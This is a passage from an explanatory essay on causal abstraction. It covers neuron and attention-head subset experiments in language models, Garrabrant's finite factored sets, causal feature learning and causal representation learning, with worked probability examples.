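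Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its answer, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it, compared with only 4 of the 13 cases where the model was more confident. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the confidence cutoff was chosen by looking at the data.

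A simple calculation shows why confidence might matter. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 0.5, and the effects add up. Overcoming a lead of 2 takes five neurons, so two separate groups fit within the 12. Overcoming a lead of 4 takes nine, so any two groups must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, but only the second seems to have an indispensable core. In Yavuz's experiments the effects roughly added up, although a group's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects.

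He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested attention heads on the indirect object task. (This is a different He from the one who studied group networks.) They took the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small and tried all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Each pair differed only in which name appeared twice. Using interchange interventions at the last word of the prompt, they measured each subset's IIA. They did the same for five models with GPT-2's architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed:

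| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

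At the 90% threshold, each model had exactly one smallest passing set among its 14 heads. This uniqueness is fragile. GPT-2 small's best three heads passed by only half a percentage point, and raising the threshold to 95% changed the answer for three of the six models. Because the variables are the same heads at both thresholds, a claim such as "three heads carry the name" is incomplete without the threshold.

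Researchers can also get such claims wrong by testing too few prompts. He and colleagues simulated the usual practice of measuring every candidate set on one batch of prompts and reporting any that passed. When the best set was really half a percentage point below the threshold, at least one set still passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

They therefore designed a test that keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough, with at most a 5% chance of confirming a false claim. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, it confirmed 220 of 223 claims of the form "some set of at most three heads is enough". Two analysts who find different sets can both accept such a claim, as long as they use the same units, replacement method and threshold.

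Confirming that no smaller set would work takes many more interventions than confirming that a given set is enough. He and colleagues needed 100 interventions to confirm that three heads were enough for Qwen2.5-0.5B to recall countries' capitals, but 114,148 to rule out every pair of heads.

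## Finite factored sets: causal inference without variables given in advance

Researchers who disagreed about GPT-2's circuits still started from the same list of heads and connections. Statistical methods for finding causes also need their variables listed in advance. Judea Pearl's method uses a set of variables and the probability of each combination of their values to work out which causal graphs could have produced those probabilities. In a 2021 talk, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this "kind of cheating" because someone has already divided the world into variables. The institute's transcript of the talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, presents an alternative that starts without a list of variables.

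### Does causation depend on how we divide up the world?

*No Causation without Reification*, a LessWrong post by Worley, argues that causal reasoning always requires us to first reify parts of the world, that is, to treat them as distinct things. We can't say "A causes B" until we have distinguished A from B, and both from everything else. Worley holds that people make these distinctions and then forget that they made them, and concludes that causation exists in our map of the world, not in the world itself.

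The argument is strongest as a claim about what causal statements require. A causal statement compares what happened with what would have happened if something had been different, so making one requires distinguishing at least two alternatives. Different distinctions can also lead to different causal claims, as Eberhardt's equivalent sets of variables show, so a list of causes is always relative to some way of dividing things up.

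Worley's stronger conclusion, that the world contains no causation, doesn't follow. Readers of the post objected that the same reasoning would rule out apples and atoms. One pointed out that "there is no causation in the territory" is itself a claim about the territory. Another compared concepts to a cookie cutter and said we supply the cutter but not the dough. Worley accepts that some feature of the world corresponds to what we call causation. So even if we choose which distinctions to draw, we don't choose which causal claims are true given those distinctions.

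This leaves open how many distinctions we have to make in advance. Garrabrant needs only a set of possible outcomes.

### Treating every partition as a variable

A partition sorts the outcomes into groups, with each outcome in exactly one group. We can think of it as a question whose possible answers are the groups, so every partition is a variable. Suppose the outcomes are the four pairs of bits, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Here are three of the variables we can define:

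| Variable | Question | Outcomes with value 0 | Outcomes with value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | What is the first bit? | 00, 01 | 10, 11 |
| Y | What is the second bit? | 00, 10 | 01, 11 |
| Z | Do the bits differ? | 00, 11 | 01, 10 |

Z is X ⊕ Y, the exclusive-or of the two bits. A researcher who starts with X and Y as the variables might never think to test Z, but in Garrabrant's framework all three have the same status.

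The framework has four main definitions:

- A factorisation is a set of variables, called factors, for which each combination of values picks out exactly one outcome. X and Y form a factorisation, and so do X and Z. For example, if the first bit is 1 and the bits differ, the outcome must be 10. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorisations.
- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.
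- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factors in common.
- One variable is before another if its history is contained in the other's. It is strictly before the other if the other's history also contains something more.

The MIRI talk illustrates these definitions with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their own state and the states of their eight neighbours. The initial states of the cells are the factors. The history of a cell's state is a block of nine initial cells after one step and 25 after two. A cell's state after one step is therefore strictly before its state after two. If two cells' blocks don't overlap, their states are orthogonal.

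In statistical applications, the factors are independent sources of randomness. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. The same is true of independence given a third variable, but this requires a more complicated definition of history because new information can link factors. For example, if we learn that two coins landed the same way, we can infer the result of one from the result of the other.

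### Inferring an order from two bits

Suppose many trials give these probabilities:

| Outcome | X | Y | Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 81% |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9% |

X and Y are dependent, because X is 0 about 1% of the time when Y is 0 and 50% of the time when Y is 1. But X and Z are independent. Each is 0 in 10% of trials, and both are 0 in 1%, which is 10% of 10%. The probabilities of the other three combinations of X and Z are also the products of the individual probabilities.

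A set of four outcomes has four factorisations. Only one of them fits these data:

| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of Z | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | Y | X, Y | No, it makes X and Y independent |
| Y and Z | Y, Z | Y | Z | No, it makes Y and Z independent |
| The whole outcome | The whole outcome | The whole outcome | The whole outcome | No, X and Z share a factor |
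| X and Z | X | X, Z | Z | Yes |

In the factorisation that fits, X is strictly before Y. However, the outcomes might hide details, so Garrabrant also allows models in which several underlying possibilities produce the same outcome. There are infinitely many such models, but X is strictly before Y in all the ones that fit:

1. X and Z are independent, so their histories have no factors in common.
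2. We can calculate X from Y and Z, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or Z. By step 1 none is in Z's, so they are all in Y's. X is therefore before Y.
3. We can calculate Z from X and Y, so every factor in Z's history is in the history of X or Y. By step 2, it must be in Y's.
4. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X is strictly before Y.

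The same argument with X and Z exchanged shows that Z is also strictly before Y.

X and Y differ 90% of the time whatever the value of X, but they differ about 99% of the time when Y is 0 and 50% of the time when Y is 1. It is therefore simpler to suppose that some independent process usually flips X to produce Y than the reverse. LiNGAM relies on a similar asymmetry in the noise.

Pearl's method gives different answers depending on which of the variables we supply:

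| Variables supplied | What the data show | What Pearl's method concludes |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | They are dependent | X causes Y, Y causes X, or they have a common cause |
| X and Z | They are independent | There is no causal link between them |
| X, Y and Z | X and Z are independent, but each depends on Y | Y causes neither X nor Z; if there are no hidden common causes, both cause Y |

So Pearl's method can reach much the same conclusion once someone thinks of including Z. If we instead supplied every possible variable, many of them would completely determine others, which causal graphs handle badly. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of numbers, the mean of the list, and a third quantity equal to the mean plus noise. Once we know either the list or the mean, learning the other gives us no more information about the third quantity.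 No causal graph can imply both of these independencies while still connecting the third quantity to the others.

Factored space models, a reworking of finite factored sets, can represent both, as well as any ordinary causal graph. For a graph in which one bit causes another, the model has three factors: the first bit, the value the second would take if the first were 0, and the value it would take if the first were 1. The first bit's history contains only its own factor, while the second's contains all three. In general, one variable is an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when it is strictly before the other in the factored space.

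### Independence by coincidence

A program could generate the same data by choosing Y first. It would set Y to 1 with probability 18%. If Y is 1, it would choose X by tossing a fair coin, and if Y is 0, it would set X to 1 with probability 81/82. In this program Y causes X, yet the argument above concludes that X is before Y.

Garrabrant's framework excludes this program because it makes X and Z independent only by coincidence. If the program set Y to 1 20% of the time and kept the same rules for X, both X and Z would be 0 about 0.98% of the time, instead of the 1.20% that independence requires. But if one process chooses X, another chooses Z and the program calculates Y from them, X and Z stay independent whatever probabilities the two processes use. The conclusion therefore assumes that the data contain no such coincidences, much like the faithfulness assumption in Pearl's method. This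 assumption is a reasonable default, but it can't be proved from the data.

Probabilities of exactly one half cause particular trouble. Suppose X records whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. These could be the probabilities:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 35% | 15% |
| Taller | 15% | 35% |

X and Y are each independent of Z. The argument above then implies that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before X, which is impossible, so no factored set fits these data. Researchers create such variables whenever they split a sample at the median.

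Garrabrant acknowledges this limit in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview with Filan. Probabilities that are simple fractions, such as one half, often produce independencies that don't come from the underlying structure, and people naturally assign such probabilities when they have no reason to favour one possibility over another. Garrabrant suggests adding symmetries to the framework, for example a rule that two factors are interchangeable, but at the time had not worked out whether the main theorem would have a counterpart in the extended framework.

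Garrabrant and colleagues later used "structural independence" to mean independence that comes from the process and not from its exact probabilities. The flips of two separate coins are structurally independent. If both coins are fair, the first result is also independent of whether the two results differ, but this no longer holds if the second coin is even slightly biased.

### "Before" is weaker than "causes"

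The MIRI talk uses "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably, but being before something in a factored set is not the same as causing it. Suppose Alice looks inside three envelopes, and Bob looks inside the same three and seven more. What Alice knows is strictly before what Bob knows, because it depends on only three of his ten envelopes. But Alice may never have spoken to Bob, and may even have looked in the envelopes after he did.

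The framework also doesn't guarantee that we can intervene on every variable it orders. In the two-bit example, changing X while keeping Z fixed has a definite effect on the outcome. But we could set Y to 1 with either X = 0 and Z = 1 or X = 1 and Z = 0. If another quantity depends on X, these two ways of setting Y may affect it differently, as with total cholesterol.

### What the method still takes as given

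Garrabrant's method needs a set of outcomes, though not a list of variables. If an instrument couldn't distinguish 01 from 11, we would have only three outcomes and couldn't define X or Z, so the inference would be impossible.

Refining the outcomes does less harm than merging them, which may leave us unable even to state the claim that X comes before Y. Suppose we later discover that each of the four outcomes covers several finer ones. We can still define X, Y and Z, and their probabilities are the same, so we can still infer by the same argument that X comes before Y.

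The method also needs data from many repeated trials, as Garrabrant told Filan. A single sequence of events, such as one person's life, doesn't provide the probabilities. And the number of variables to consider grows extremely fast:

| Bits | Outcomes | Possible variables | Factorisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,140 | 1,681 |
| 4 | 16 | 10,480,142,147 | 181,880,899,201 |

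Ten bits have 1,024 possible outcomes, and the number of possible variables has well over a thousand digits. Allowing for hidden details makes the number of models infinite, so a computer can't check them all. In 2021 Garrabrant listed as open problems whether any procedure could always determine which orderings follow from a set of independence facts, and how to do so efficiently. Garrabrant thought a program might search for short proofs like the one above.

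The set of outcomes must also be finite. Garrabrant shows why with infinite strings of bits, in which each bit is a factor. Two questions about such a string are whether all its bits are 0 and whether all its bits are 1. If the bits are independent, the answer to at least one question is "yes" with probability zero, so the answers are always independent. But both answers depend on every bit, so the questions aren't orthogonal, and the main theorem fails.

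Some variables don't have a history. We can tell whether an infinite string of bits contains finitely many 1s without looking at the first bit, the first hundred or the first million. Since we can always ignore more bits, there is no smallest set that determines the answer.

### Can this separate green from grue?

Garrabrant thinks the method can help identify natural concepts as well as order. In an example from the MIRI talk, separate processes choose a symbol's number (0 or 1) and its colour (blue or green). Combining number and colour with exclusive-or gives a version of "grue". If colour is independent of number but grue isn't, then colour comes before grue by the argument above, which makes grue the derived concept.

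This breaks the symmetry in Goodman's puzzle using probabilities alone. However, it needs data on every combination of colour and number, and in Goodman's version nobody has data on the colours of unobserved emeralds. The method therefore gives a reason to prefer colour when we can examine all the cases, but doesn't solve the original problem of induction.

Garrabrant calls the underlying view "variable non-realism", meaning that a variable is nothing more than the information it contains. Worley might agree with this. But Garrabrant doesn't conclude that every division is equally good, because the probabilities can show that some variables are more basic than others.

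Garrabrant also speculated to Filan that the neurons of a trained network might be like grue, a transformed version of some more natural set of variables, but did not expect to apply the mathematics directly. Garrabrant and colleagues mention interpretability as a possible use but don't develop it. A network has a well-defined set of states, because computers store its activations with finite precision. The obstacle is the size of that set, since even ten neurons that could only be on or off would have 1,024 states.

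### Grouping states by their effects

Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona took a more practical approach called causal feature learning. It starts with detailed measurements, such as the pixels of an image, and an effect, such as a person's response to the image. Two images belong to the same group if showing either one would lead to the same probabilities for the response. Each group is one value of a new variable, the coarsest one that keeps all the information about how images affect the response.

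In a simplified example, horizontal bars in an image make a response more likely. Vertical bars have no effect, but a hidden factor makes both vertical bars and the response more common. With made-up numbers, the chance of a response might be:

| Image | When the image occurs naturally | When a researcher chooses the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical bar only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal bar only | 60% | 75% |
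| Both bars | 90% | 75% |

Observation gives four groups of images, but experiment gives only two, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. Chalupka and colleagues proved that, apart from coincidences, the experimental groups can be obtained by merging observational ones. Researchers can therefore group the images using observational data, then experiment on one image from each group instead of on every image.

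In the cholesterol example, this method would group people by the balance of LDL and HDL if the effect is heart disease risk, but by HDL alone if the effect is Disease 1. The variables therefore depend on which effect researchers choose in advance.

Chalupka and colleagues also applied the method to maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific. Without any information about past climate events, it found groups that corresponded to El Niño and La Niña. Grouping the temperature maps alone did not reveal these patterns. But nobody can set the winds over an ocean to test whether they have the supposed effect, so the result shows that the method can find useful variables, not that it has identified causes. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat wind as the possible cause and temperature as the effect.

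### Recovering hidden variables

Researchers in causal representation learning also start with measurements such as pixels, but they assume that a set of hidden causal variables produced them. For a photograph, the hidden variables could be the positions of the objects and the direction of the light. The researchers try to recover these variables and the causal graph that connects them.

Observations alone usually aren't enough to identify hidden variables. Suppose two hidden variables are independent and have the same normal distribution, centered at zero. If we plot one against the other and rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are also independent and have the same distribution, so we can't determine which pair is the original, however much data we collect. Researchers need further information, such as data from interventions or assumptions about the variables' distributions.

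Chandler Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that one intervention on each hidden variable can be enough to recover the variables, if they affect one another linearly and the measurements are linear mixtures of them. Researchers don't need to know which variable each intervention changed. The order and scale of the variables remain undetermined, but changing either is a harmless recoding.

But this result assumes that each intervention changes a single hidden variable. If each intervention changed one variable from a different set, the experimenter would recover that set instead. So the interventions help determine which variables count as the true ones, much as the elementary actions did for Janzing and Mejia.

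None of these methods starts from undivided experience, as Worley would expect. They differ in what researchers have to supply:

| Method | What researchers supply | What they can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's method | Variables and their joint probabilities | Some or all of the arrows between the variables |
| Finite factored sets | Outcomes and their probabilities | Which variables come before others |
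| Causal feature learning | Detailed measurements, a chosen effect, and experiments or assumptions about hidden causes | The coarsest variables that preserve the effect |
| Causal representation learning | Measurements, assumptions about how hidden variables produce them, and often interventions | The hidden variables and the arrows between them |
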